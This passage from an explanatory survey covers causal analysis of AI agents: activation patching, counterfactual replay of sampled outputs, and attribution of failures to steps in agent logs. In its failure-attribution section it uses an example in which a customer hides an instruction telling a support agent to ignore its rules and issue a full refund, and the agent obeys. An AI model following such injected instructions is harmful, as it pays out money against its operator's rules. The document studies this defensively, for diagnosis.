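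The theorem shows that the policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan. A programmer could work out the best action for every goal and situation in advance and store the answers in a table. An agent that only looked up its actions in that table would satisfy the theorem without predicting anything as it acted. The theorem does not cover the Sokoban network, because that network has a single fixed goal. The evidence that it plans comes from editing its activations.

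Recovering the model is an experiment, because the analyst has to set the goals. A log of an agent pursuing one goal would not contain the choices the method needs.

### From the door to the reward

A cause can reach an action through planning or memory. In the floor-memory maze, the cue could influence the final turn through the agent's position or through its memory, and the push separated these two routes. In their key-door experiment, Déletang and colleagues tried to measure how much of an effect travels along one route.

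A room contains a key and a door, with a reward behind the door. The door starts open or closed at random, and the agent needs the key only if the door is closed. Agent A trained with both open and closed doors. Agent B trained only with closed doors and takes the key even when the door is open.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the key when the door is closed | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Takes the key when the door is open | 51.3% | 99.6% |
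| Gets the reward when the door is closed | 96.0% | 98.8% |
| Gets the reward when the door is open | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Gets the reward if the analyst makes it take the key | 97.9% | 99.3% |
| Gets the reward if the analyst stops it taking the key | 49.7% | 33.4% |

An analyst who relied on the ordinary log would underestimate how much agent A needs the key. A got the reward in 98.9% of the runs where it did not take the key, but it leaves the key only when the door is open. When the analyst prevents A from taking the key whether or not the door is open, A's success rate falls to about half.

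To estimate the effect of the door on the reward by way of the key, Déletang and colleagues chain two effects together:

f(door) = Σₖ P(reward | do(key = k)) × P(key = k | do(door))

For agent A, this gives

- closed: 0.979 × 0.998 + 0.497 × 0.002 = 0.978
- open: 0.979 × 0.513 + 0.497 × 0.487 = 0.744

The difference is 0.234 for agent A and about 0.001 for agent B, because B takes the key either way. The comparison correctly shows that the door's state influences whether A takes the key and has almost no influence on whether B does.

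The size of A's effect is harder to interpret. The 0.744 is meant to apply when the door is open, but A gets the reward in 99.5% of those runs. The two figures differ because the 0.497 is an average over open and closed doors. Without the key, A almost always succeeds if the door is open and never if it is closed, so the formula counts failures that could not happen with the door open. Chaining the two effects like this is safe only if the door has no other influence on the reward, but a closed door also blocks the way.

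The remedy is to keep the door in one state and change only how often the agent takes the key. The technical report does not do this calculation, but its estimates are enough to do it if the door was closed in half the runs. With the door closed, A succeeds about 96% of the time with the key and never without it. Raising the rate at which it takes the key from 0.513 (its rate when the door is open) to 0.998 (its rate when the door is closed) therefore raises its success rate by 0.96 × (0.998 − 0.513), or about 0.47. With the door open, the same change has almost no effect. The published 0.234 is the average of these two effects.

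Separating the routes also explains why closing the door has such a small overall effect, because it reveals two large effects that nearly cancel. An analyst who looked only at the overall effect would miss them. Closing the door lowers A's success rate by only 3.5 percentage points, from 99.5% to 96.0%. If A still took the key only 51.3% of the time, its success rate would fall by about 50 points, to about 49%. Fetching the key more often recovers about 47 of those points.

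To check this in a simulator, the analyst could show A an open door until it has either taken or passed the key, then close the door and stop A from going back. A would then decide about the key as it does when the door is open, but the rest of the run would take place with the door closed.

### The same test inside a network

Activation patching applies this idea to the parts of a neural network. *PatchLens* (2026) describes it as causal mediation analysis. Here, the mediator is an activation rather than a key.

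The analyst starts with two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The model completes these with "Paris" and "Rome". The analyst runs the Eiffel Tower prompt and saves the activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt but replaces one activation with the corresponding one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation carries information about the landmark that the model uses. The rest of the run starts from the Colosseum prompt, so the result is specific to that prompt, just as the 0.47 is specific to a closed door and is not an average over both doors.

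*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes two directions of patching. The analyst can restore a correct activation in a run that otherwise goes wrong, to test whether it is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, or put a wrong activation into a normal run, to test whether the original was necessary.

Corrupting a component and restoring it can give conflicting results. If either of two components can produce the answer alone, corrupting one has no effect because the other still works, so neither looks necessary. If the model needs both, restoring only one has no effect, so neither looks sufficient. An analyst who only corrupts or only restores components can therefore miss some that matter.

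Ordinary patching also does not show which route an effect takes. A component's output may reach the answer only through a second component, or it may go there directly while the second component strengthens or weakens it. Path patching separates these possibilities by passing the changed activation to one chosen component and leaving all other components' inputs unchanged. Zhang and colleagues asked the same kind of question about robot arms, and found that cutting the direct route from instruction to movement made the arm more accurate.

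### Does a language model plan its rhymes?

The difference between probing and patching is especially clear in work on rhyme. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) gave language models the first line of a couplet, such as one ending in "fright", and had them write the second. They trained probes to predict the second line's final word from the activations at the line break, before the model had written any of that line.

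In the largest models of all three families tested, the probes did much better at the line break than at the words that followed. This suggests that the models choose a rhyme before they start the line. But the activations at the line break could also just contain information about "fright" that the models never read from there.

Ma and Rui replaced the activation at the line break with one from a couplet that had a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the new lines switched to the other rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, almost none did. In those two models, replacing the activation at the word "fright" usually changed the rhyme, whichever layer was patched. Both models therefore drew the rhyme from that word, although a probe could also find it at the line break.

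The 63% comes from five pairs of prompts with 20 samples each, and its 95% interval runs from 48% to 78%. The difference from the other two models is too large for that uncertainty to explain.

Ma and Rui then looked for the parts of Gemma that carry the rhyme to the line break. Patching single attention heads, which copy information between positions in the text, had no measurable effect. Patching five of them together switched the rhyme 46% of the time, and patching only the path from the rhyme word through those heads switched it 57% of the time. Testing the heads only one at a time would have missed their combined effect.

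Even a representation that controls a later word may not be a plan. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, call an internal representation a plan only if it causes the model to produce a particular word later and also shapes the words that lead up to it. They point out that predicting future outputs is not enough, because a probe could predict many future outputs of a model that just counts 0, 2, 4, 6.

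Their simplest test is the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which should end with "an accountant". The model has to choose "an" before it writes "accountant". Of the five sizes of Qwen-3 they studied in detail, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, reliably chose "an" where it was needed. Suppressing its internal features for the planned word made "an" less likely. Boosting such features in cases where the models had failed made "an" more likely.

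Most of the "accountant" feature's effect on the choice of "an" passes through other features, such as ones that promote that word. When Hanna and Ameisen boosted the feature while holding all the others fixed, which blocks any indirect route, the effect became much smaller. This counts against the less interesting explanation that the feature happens to push the output directly towards "an". In couplets, the same models often identified a rhyme in advance, but the researchers found no sign that the rhyme shaped the words leading up to it.

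Probes have a further weakness when the plan is long, because a powerful probe may do some of the planning itself. A probe that predicts a route one move at a time can build a sensible continuation from its own earlier predictions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* guards against this by having its probe predict all the moves at once. Like probes, newer tools that describe activations in words may report information that the model does not use.

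### When patching gives the wrong answer

Patching intervenes on the network, but its results depend on the analyst's choices. It can only find components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Comparing a prompt about the Colosseum's location with one about the Eiffel Tower's will not reveal the components that recognise a question about location, because both prompts use them. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the way an analyst corrupts the prompt and measures the output can also change which components appear important. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that one patch may change several correlated variables, so the analyst can attribute the effect to the wrong one.

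Networks can also compensate when researchers disable a component, because others that are normally inactive may take over its function. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which such backups made up for about 70% of the loss, so the disabled component appeared less than a third as important as it was.

The opposite error is to find an effect that the network never produces by itself. Patched activations often fall outside the range that ordinary inputs produce, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found across a wide range of methods. These activations may trigger a pathway that is otherwise inactive. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) showed that this can happen when a patch changes only part of an activation.

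In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested how easily analysts could tell when a patch was misleading. They planted hidden pathways in four language models, set so that none of the test prompts would activate them. The models therefore behaved as before, but the researchers could switch the pathways off and see which patches had depended on them. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", simple measures of how far a patch moved activations from their normal values were worse than guessing at identifying the misleading patches.

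Methods that search for the most effective patch were particularly vulnerable, because they select whatever changes the answer, whether or not the model normally uses it. In the same task, 81% to 100% of one such method's successes came mainly through planted pathways, except where the researchers had kept every affected unit within its normal range.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches relied on unusual activity in individual units. The figure was about 30% for Qwen2.5-7B in a subject–verb agreement task, but only when the researchers deliberately excluded the most likely genuine signal from the search. Ordinary patches may therefore seldom mislead in this way. However, Liu and Chen's check is unreliable when each unit stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual, so hidden pathways could be more common than these figures suggest.

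A well-chosen control can rule out the possibility that a patch changes the output merely by disrupting the model. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) patched two neighbouring positions in a text to see which one carried the confidence that a model would state in its answer. Both patches disturbed the activations by nearly the same small amount. Patching one position restored 24.3% of the original confidence and patching the other restored none, so general disruption can't explain the difference.

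## What would it have done in this run if one thing had been different?

In the key-door room, agent A takes the key in 51.3% of runs when the door is open. Suppose that in one run the door was closed and A took the key. Would A still have taken the key in that run if the door had been open? From the rate alone, an analyst would estimate a chance of about half. But the key's position also varies between runs, and A might always take a key that lies on its way to an open door and ignore any other. If so, the analyst can answer with a definite yes or no by checking where the key was in that run.

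*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) distinguishes what usually happens after an action from what would have happened in the same episode. Two plausible simulated futures can still make a bad comparison, because they may differ in a hidden background factor as well as in the action. Rerunning a stochastic agent after a change does not remove this problem. As Shah notes, the reruns give a distribution of outcomes, which shows how often each outcome occurs.

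Answering a question about one run takes the same three steps used earlier for the maze with the lamp. Pearl calls them abduction (inferring the hidden facts from what happened), action (making the change) and prediction. The hidden fact in the maze was a coin toss, but in other cases it can be the kind of agent or the random numbers the agent used.

In reinforcement learning, "counterfactual explanation" often refers instead to a search like the one Gajcin and colleagues ran on their bike-sharing agent. One of their methods, RACCER-Rewind, starts from a different decision and searches for a sequence of past actions that would have led to it. This took about 71 seconds per explanation. The method favours sequences that lead to the new decision reliably across different chance events, so it does not show what would have happened under the chance events of the original run.

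### One red pill and an unknown agent

Déletang and colleagues built an environment with two identical rooms, each containing a red pill and a green pill. Each room has a gate, and one of the two gates opens at random. An agent of unknown type goes through the left gate and takes the red pill. Would it have taken the red pill if the right gate had opened instead?

An analyst with full access could restore the start of the run, open the other gate and watch what the agent does. Déletang and colleagues assumed that this was impossible, which may be true when the agent acts in the real world or belongs to a company that restricts access to it. They instead used a reference population of two agents, one trained to prefer red pills and the other to prefer green ones. They measured what each agent did and assumed that the unknown agent was equally likely to be of either type.

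In their model, an agent takes its preferred colour with probability 0.996 and the other colour with probability 0.004. The three steps are then:

- Infer the type: P(red-loving | took red) = (0.5 × 0.996) / (0.5 × 0.996 + 0.5 × 0.004) = 0.996.
- Make the change: open the right gate and leave the agent's type as it was.
- Predict: P(would have taken red) = 0.996 × 0.996 + 0.004 × 0.004 ≈ 0.992.

The two agents may never have taken the wrong colour, because the flat prior also gives 0.996 after 250 runs without an exception.

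The answer depends much more on the reference population. If only one agent in a hundred loved red, the same observation would give a probability of about 71%. If the population instead had a third, equally common type that takes red in the left room and green in the right, the probability would drop to about 50%, because the observed run fits this type as well as it fits a red-lover. Déletang and colleagues accept that without a suitable reference population, an analyst can't make meaningful counterfactual claims about the agent.

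### Dawid's objection

They also acknowledge the statistician Philip Dawid's objection that nobody can check such claims. In *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals* (2000), he argues that we can never observe what would have happened or test our assumptions about it, even though our conclusions may depend on those assumptions.

Dawid separates counterfactuals from hypotheticals, which he describes in *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023) as a kind of forecasting. A developer deciding whether to change an agent's prompt needs only a forecast, and can get one from behaviour rates. An investigator who wants to know whether the old prompt caused a particular accident is asking a counterfactual question. Dawid accepts that counterfactuals are relevant to the causes of past events, but warns that some ambiguity may remain even without statistical uncertainty.

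Shpitser and Pearl reply in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012) that analysts need a formal theory of counterfactuals to tell which are testable and what further assumptions would make the others testable. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (Ding, 2023) takes a middle position, agreeing with Dawid about the joint distribution of the two outcomes but not about each outcome separately. In the gated room, an experimenter can measure how often an agent takes red behind the left gate and how often it does so behind the right. But no ordinary run shows both outcomes, because only one gate opens.

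The dispute is still active. In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023), Dawid and Senn call a proposal by Pearl and others for choosing patients' treatments "dangerously misguided".

### When the agent chooses at random

Nobody can observe what an agent would do both with and without a change in the same run. This matters little if the agent's behaviour is nearly certain under each condition, but it matters a great deal if the agent chooses at random. Suppose an agent goes left with probability 0.6, and some change to its surroundings would lower this to 0.4. If it went left in one run without the change, would it have gone right with the change?

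Imagine 100 equally likely random seeds, sorted by what the agent would do with each seed under both conditions. Here are three ways the seeds could divide:

| Without the change → with it | Few switch | Independent | All switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| left → left | 40 | 24 | 0 |
| left → right | 20 | 36 | 60 |
| right → left | 0 | 16 | 40 |
| right → right | 40 | 24 | 0 |
| Chance it would have gone right, given that it went left | 1/3 | 0.6 | 1 |

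In every column, the agent goes left with 60 seeds without the change and with 40 seeds after it. An experiment that uses a fresh seed for each run can measure these two totals very precisely, but can't show how the seeds divide among the rows. The possible answers are therefore

(0.6 + 0.6 − 1) / 0.6 ≤ P(would have gone right | went left) ≤ 0.6 / 0.6

or anywhere from 1/3 to 1, however many runs the analyst makes. The two 0.6s on the left are the probability of going left without the change and of going right with it. They add up to more than 1, so at least 20 seeds must be in the "left → right" row. The same calculation for the gated room gives a range of only 0.992 to 1.

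The first and last columns correspond to two simple computer programs that each draw a number between 0 and 1. One goes left if the number is below the current probability of going left. That probability is 0.6 without the change and 0.4 with it, so only runs with draws between 0.4 and 0.6 switch from left to right. The other program takes the currently more probable action if the number is below 0.6. That action is left without the change and right with it, so every run that went left would have gone right.

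With more than two outcomes, the order in which a program lists them can produce odd results. Oberst and Sontag (2019) give an example in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* with four outcomes, whose probabilities are 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2. Changing the action changes these to 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Suppose the second outcome occurred. If the program lists the outcomes in numerical order, the third would have occurred after the change, even though its probability fell and the second's stayed the same. If the program lists the fourth before the third, the fourth would have occurred.

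### How Gumbel-max sampling picks one answer

Oberst and Sontag propose a condition called counterfactual stability, which rules out the odd result. Under this condition, a different outcome can replace the one that occurred only if its probability has grown relative to that of the original outcome. With two outcomes, this implies an older assumption called monotonicity, under which a change that makes "right" more likely overall never turns a "right" into a "left". The "right → left" row must then be empty, so only the first column remains and the answer is 1/3.

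Gumbel-max sampling satisfies the condition for any number of outcomes. The program draws a separate random number gₐ for each action a, using the formula gₐ = −log(−log u), where u is uniform between 0 and 1. These numbers follow what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution. The program then chooses the action with the highest total:

action = argmaxₐ [log p(a) + gₐ]

Choosing the action with the highest total selects each action with exactly its intended probability p(a). For the counterfactual, the analyst keeps the g values, substitutes the new probabilities, and finds the highest total again. If nobody recorded the g values, the analyst draws many sets that would have produced the observed action and repeats the calculation with each.

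In the example, the agent goes left if g(left) − g(right) exceeds log(0.4/0.6), or about −0.41. After the change, the difference must exceed log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. It exceeds the lower threshold in 60% of draws and the higher one in 40%. The agent switches from left to right in the 20% of draws that fall between the thresholds, which is 1/3 of the draws in which it originally went left.

Oberst and Sontag say that data alone can't distinguish Gumbel-max from any other mechanism with the same probabilities, so data can't show that it is the right choice. The argument for it is that it gives intuitive answers, but intuition may not be a good guide in every application.

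Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, would answer 0.6 if the model includes every real cause of the agent's choice and the choice is still random. Beckers argues that the outcomes with and without the change are then independent, so knowing that the agent went left doesn't help predict what it would have done with the change. Beckers agrees with Dawid that analysts should not invent hidden variables to make the world deterministic, and with Pearl that counterfactuals still have a meaning. Beckers notes that analysts can sometimes know a model is complete when people built the system, as with AI. But a program's random-number generator is also part of the system, and if the model includes it, the answer depends on how the program uses the numbers.

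Even an uncertain counterfactual can help an analyst decide which runs to read. Oberst and Sontag trained a treatment policy on 1,000 simulated sepsis patients, with the patients' glucose levels and diabetes status hidden. Off-policy evaluation wrongly rated this policy better than the one that had produced the data. Gumbel-max counterfactuals gave an equally optimistic estimate overall, but they showed which patients it came from. In about 10% of the runs, the patient died but, according to the counterfactuals, would probably have lived under the new policy. In one of these runs, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low.

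### What a recorded seed settles

An analyst who knows the program and has the random numbers it used doesn't need to assume Gumbel-max or anything else. The analyst can make the change, rerun the program with the same numbers, and see exactly what it would have done.

However, the analyst has to reuse each random number at the position where the model originally used it. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that says its favourite colour is blue, "the color of the sea". To find out how the answer would have continued with "purple", the analyst replaces "blue" and has the model write the rest. If the analyst restarted from the original seed, the model would choose the word after "purple" using the random number it originally used for the first word of its reply. Chatzi and colleagues therefore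 save the random number generator's state at every word.

Even with the recorded numbers, the answer also depends on the program. Suppose a company replaces the first of the two left-right programs with the second. Every behaviour rate stays the same, but the chance that the change would have sent a left-going run to the right rises from 1/3 to 1. This matters if the analyst wants to know how far the agent's surroundings were to blame for its action, since few people would want the answer to depend on how a program orders its options.

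The analyst can still reuse the original run's random numbers after the two versions diverge, but it is less clear in what sense the versions then had the same luck. The fiftieth number, for example, may have selected a verb in the original text and a name in the new one.

### Rewriting what a language model wrote

Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write a story about a Captain Lyra. They then changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and had the model rewrite the rest using the same random numbers. The second sentence was identical, and the third began the same way before diverging. Lyra loses everything by reaching for treasure, while Maeve wishes for her lost love and gets him back. With new random numbers, the story diverged after a few words. The researchers also changed single words in answers to 2,000 questions. For both models they tested, reusing the random numbers gave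 continuations closer to the originals than drawing new ones did.

The researchers then used the method to look for bias. Llama 3 generated census records for 114 fictional people, and the median income was the same for men and women. When the researchers changed each person's sex and generated the records again with the same random numbers, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most women's stayed the same or rose. An experiment with fresh random numbers could also find an average difference, but it would probably need more records, because the random numbers would change along with sex.

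If nobody saved the random numbers, an analyst can infer plausible ones from the text. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) does this to study the effects of editing a model. One edit was meant to move the Louvre from Paris to Rome. In 75 sentences that originally placed the museum in Paris, 54.6% of the rewritten versions placed it in Rome and the rest kept it in Paris. Other details changed too. In one sentence, the Louvre's founder changed from Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian, and the founding date from 1308 to 1108. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies the same idea to student writing, reusing the inferred random numbers to produce a similar essay that would get a different score.

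For agents, making the original words more likely in the counterfactual can be a mistake, because the same words can stand for a different action. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent in a text game that meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. If the bear is replaced with a lion, option 2 is to face the animal. Gumbel-max sampling makes "2" more likely because the agent chose it before, so it makes the agent more likely to face the lion even though it hid from the bear.

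The alternative method first classifies what the action meant, here as cautious or courageous. It then predicts that meaning in the new situation and picks an action that fits. This needs only samples from the model, not access to its internals. The test used 250 short biographies by GPT-2 XL, with the model altered to write about women instead of men. The most likely profession changed in 4% of cases with this method and in 40% with word-level replay.

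The comparison shows that the method keeps the profession fixed, as designed, but not that the altered model would have kept it. If the model associates some jobs with men, a different profession may be the correct answer. The method addresses what an agent of this character would do instead of what the program would have written. An investigator may well prefer that question, but the answer then depends on which traits the analyst chose to preserve.

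### Checking predictions against a known answer

*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) measures how accurately we can predict what an agent would have done under a different request when the agent also acts on its surroundings. An operator asks a Llama 3 agent to configure a mobile-phone base station. The agent sets it up, receives measurements of speed and delay, and writes a report. The operator then wants to know what the agent would have reported if the request had been different, for example with more users.

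The researchers record the agent's random numbers, so they can replay its choices exactly. They don't have the network's random conditions, so they use a neural network to infer them from the original measurements. A simplified simulator then predicts how the network would have responded to the new settings. The "real" network is itself a more detailed simulation, so the researchers rerun it with the new request and the same seed to get the true response.

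They compared their predictions with two kinds of fresh run, neither of which used information from the original episode. The figures are averages over 100 test cases.

| | Counterfactual method | Fresh run, detailed network | Fresh run, simplified simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in speed | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Average error in delay | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Report judged closest to the known answer | 92% | 8% | 0% |

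The counterfactual method used a cruder simulator but did better than a fresh run of the detailed network. Evidently, knowing the conditions of the original episode helped more than a more realistic model did. The 92% comes from a language model picking the closest of three reports, so it is not the share of reports that were correct.

Farzaneh and colleagues also produce sets of reports, adding to each set until it is likely enough to contain one that matches the correct answer. The user chooses how often a set may fail to contain a match. Calibrating this took 150 more cases with known answers, which the researchers could get only because they could rerun their simulated network with the same seed. Operators of a physical network can't rerun the same moment with a different request, so they would have to assume that a guarantee calibrated in simulation also holds for the real network.

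## Which step in a long run caused the failure?

When a long run fails, a developer usually wants to know which step to fix. Suppose a customer hides an instruction in a message to a support agent, telling it to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to pay, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. Shah uses this example to show that the most obvious step to blame can be the wrong one, since the step that issued the refund only carried out a decision the agent had already made.

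Researchers call this problem failure attribution. Most of them look for the decisive step, the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that keeps everything before step t the same, replaces the agent's action at t with a correct one, and lets the agent continue from there. The decisive step is the smallest t for which the agent then succeeds.

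This definition is counterfactual, but most methods only read the log. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that one of them, AgentLocate, adopts the definition but, according to its own description, "does not execute" the correction. People reading the same log can also disagree about which step to mark, for example when an agent misreads a date at step 3 and acts on it at step 9. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore separates the origin of a failure from the step that human labellers call decisive.

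### Reading the log

The benchmark Who&When (2025) contains logs of failures from 127 multi-agent systems, in which several language-model agents share a task. People marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log. The best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

Newer models are better at finding the decisive step. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested several of them on Who&When logs, where the short runs average 9 steps and the long ones 29.

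| Model | Right step, short runs | Right step, long runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.9% | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% |

The percentages for long runs are all multiples of 1/28, so the best and worst models probably differ by only four of these runs. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) got similar results, 47.6% and 34.5%, from the activations of a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B.

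Finding the step that caused a failure is hard partly because an early mistake often looks harmless, while its consequences look terrible. In one Who&When log, an agent clicks the wrong link at step 12, lands on an irrelevant page, and tries and fails to recover in later steps. A method that searches for the worst-looking step will tend to choose one of those failed attempts rather than step 12.

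### Planting the error

*Who&When Pro* (2026) replays a successful run exactly up to some step, injects an error there and lets the run continue. If the run then fails, the error's location is already known, so nobody has to judge which step was decisive. The paper produced 12,326 labelled failures this way, from 26 benchmarks.

Planted errors also complicate attribution. Agents recover from some of them, and *When Failures Propagate* (2026) excludes those runs from its attribution scoring because they contain no failure to explain. *CatchBench* (2026) does not use *Who&When Pro*, partly because several failures can start from the same successful run and the released data do not identify which failures share a run.

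A planted error may also leave traces that an ordinary error would not. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) tested whether a program could find the planted step without understanding the failure. They trained a simple classifier to score each step from its words alone, without access to the task or any other step. It can't detect, for example, that an agent is about to put down a book it never found.

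The classifier found the planted step in all 311 runs of ALFAgent, which plays text games, and in 95.2% of 3,276 runs of smolagents. GPT-4.1 read whole ALFAgent logs and found the step in 58.8% of them. The words that most influenced the classifier included "already", "so" and "now". Of the eight text systems in the benchmark, only ALFAgent and smolagents record the agent's reasoning. Without that reasoning, the classifier's accuracy on ALFAgent fell to 21.2%.

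ALFAgent's logs contain a second giveaway. In 310 of the 311 runs, the agent's written reasoning stops at the planted error. Xu and Gao trained two language models on the benchmark's labels, and both then found the error almost every time. To test what the models had learned, the researchers added reasoning to the steps after the error. The smaller model's accuracy fell by 98 to 99 percentage points and the larger one's by 31 to 36. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, lost 4 and 9 points. The trained models had evidently learned to look for where the reasoning stopped.

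Xu and Gao also examined AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes planted errors with natural ones.

| | Word classifier | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors (108) | 65.7% | 48.1% |
| Natural errors (55) | 20.0% | 54.5% |
| All errors (163) | 50.3% | 50.3% |

The overall tie depends entirely on the mix of failures in the set. Part of the contrast may come from the type of task, because every coding failure in the set was planted. Counting only tasks that use tools and environments reduces the classifier's advantage on planted errors from 45.7 to 12.5 points.

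*RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, November 2026) shows a similar contrast between planted and natural errors. Its method ranks the steps of a run by the words and word fragments they contain. It finds the right step in 90.9% of the text failures in *Who&When Pro*, but in only 27.1% of the natural failures in another benchmark, TraceElephant. This gap overstates the difference between planted and natural errors, because the natural runs are longer, with about 27 steps to choose from instead of 6, and the method had far fewer of them to learn from.

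Planted errors can still be useful for training. *AgenTracer* trained a small model on failures labelled by replay and fault injection, and the model beat much larger ones on the Who&When benchmark by up to 18 points.

A method can also guess the labelled step from its position alone. In the data that Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, a rule that always names the last step is right 67% to 96% of the time. Many of these agents gave up while they could still have completed the task, and the label then goes to the point where they gave up. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failures and found only 66 in which some action had made the goal unreachable. On those 66, the last-step rule did little better than chance.

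### Redrawing one step

To find out whether a step mattered, an analyst can change it and run the agent again. Shah's method, Causal Agent Replay, works as follows:

1. Keep the agent's actions before step k as they were.
2. Have the same model choose its action at step k again.
3. Let the agent continue to the end, and record whether the outcome is bad.
4. Repeat this many times, and compare the share of bad outcomes with the outcome of the original run.

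The difficulty is that the agent also makes all its later choices again. Suppose that the support agent falls for the hidden instruction 30% of the time, whatever it finds when it looks up the order, and always carries out its decision. Redrawing each step would then give these results:

| Step redrawn | Reruns that end in a wrong refund |
|---|---|
| Looks up the order | 30% |
| Decides to pay | 30% |
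| Issues the refund | 100% |
| Writes the confirmation | 100% |

Every rerun from the order lookup includes a new decision, which is the only reason the lookup seems to matter as much as the decision. Shah therefore chooses the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. This is the point of commitment, the last point at which choosing again could save the run. In the example, it is the decision to pay.

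The answer can depend on how many reruns the analyst makes. If the agent still had a 3% chance of avoiding the refund just before issuing it, 20 reruns from that step would often all end in a refund. In a thousand reruns, the agent would avoid the refund about 30 times, and the rule would then choose the refund step, even though the agent had already lost most of its chance of avoiding the refund at the decision.

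Redrawing also can't locate a mistake that the agent makes every time. If the agent always followed the hidden instruction, every row of the table would show 100%. To locate the mistake, the analyst would have to force a different action.

### When either of two errors would have been enough

An agent has to refund the right order by the right amount. In the failed run, it chose the wrong order and also calculated the amount from an outdated price list. If the analyst corrects only one of these errors, the run still fails because of the other. A test that corrects one error at a time would therefore suggest that neither step caused the failure.

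Shah handles interacting steps with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the contributors. Let v(S) be the probability of failure when the steps in the set S keep their original actions and the agent chooses all the others afresh. The analyst starts with no steps fixed, fixes them one at a time, and records how much each one raises the probability of failure. A step's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders. With two steps, the value of step 1 is

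φ₁ = ½ [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({1, 2}) − v({2})]

Suppose two steps each independently go wrong in 30% of fresh attempts. The table compares a task that fails only if both steps go wrong with one that fails if either does.

| Steps that keep their original error | Failure, if it takes both errors | Failure, if either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 9% | 51% |
| Step 1 only | 30% | 100% |
| Step 2 only | 30% | 100% |
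| Both | 100% | 100% |
| Shapley value of each step | 0.455 | 0.245 |

In the refund case, where either error is enough to cause the failure, each step's share is ½ (1 − 0.51) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0.245. The two steps get equal shares, although correcting either one alone would have changed nothing. The shares add up to 0.49 rather than 1 because the agent would have failed 51% of the time even with both errors corrected. Shah tested the case where failure requires both errors in a small artificial model and estimated shares of 0.44 and 0.45, close to the exact value.

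The point-of-commitment rule would be misleading in the refund case. A rerun from step 1 lets the agent redo both steps and fails 51% of the time. A rerun from step 2 always fails, because the agent has already chosen the wrong order. Under the rule, the choice of order alone would therefore count as the cause.

Fixing only one of the errors might still be worthwhile. Preventing the wrong choice of order would not have made this run succeed if the price error had remained, but it would reduce the failure rate in future runs from 51% to 30%.

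Shapley values take a lot of computation for long runs, because each extra step doubles the number of sets of steps, so Shah estimates them from a random sample of step orderings. Keeping a late action while changing an earlier one can also produce a run that makes no sense, such as a refund for an order that the agent never looked up. Shah has checked both methods only on artificial models with known answers.

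### Trying out a correction

In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) have a language model propose three small corrections for each step of a failed run. They count a step as responsible if any of its corrections leads to success. They repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%) this way, but re-executed the corrected runs only for programming tasks. For maths problems, web searches and medical browsing, a model predicted whether the correction would have worked, so those repairs rest partly on judgement.

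Testing a correction also requires a control for luck. If an agent had a 30% chance of succeeding from some step without the correction, at least one of three reruns would succeed about 66% of the time.

In *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a language model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action. The software restores the state before that step, makes the replacement, and lets the original agent continue five times. As a control, it does the same with the agent's original action. The score is the difference between the two success rates. The software also deletes explanatory text from the replacement action so that the language model can't send the agent a plan.

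The 62 failures came from the simulated back office of an online shop and were chosen because the agent failed repeatedly and seldom recovered without help. Grok 4.7 had the highest score, raising the success rate by 51.3 points, but the differences among the 13 models were too small to rank them reliably. Five of the failures could not be repaired by any model. Forcing a strong model to act at the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points, so the last-step shortcut does not work well here.

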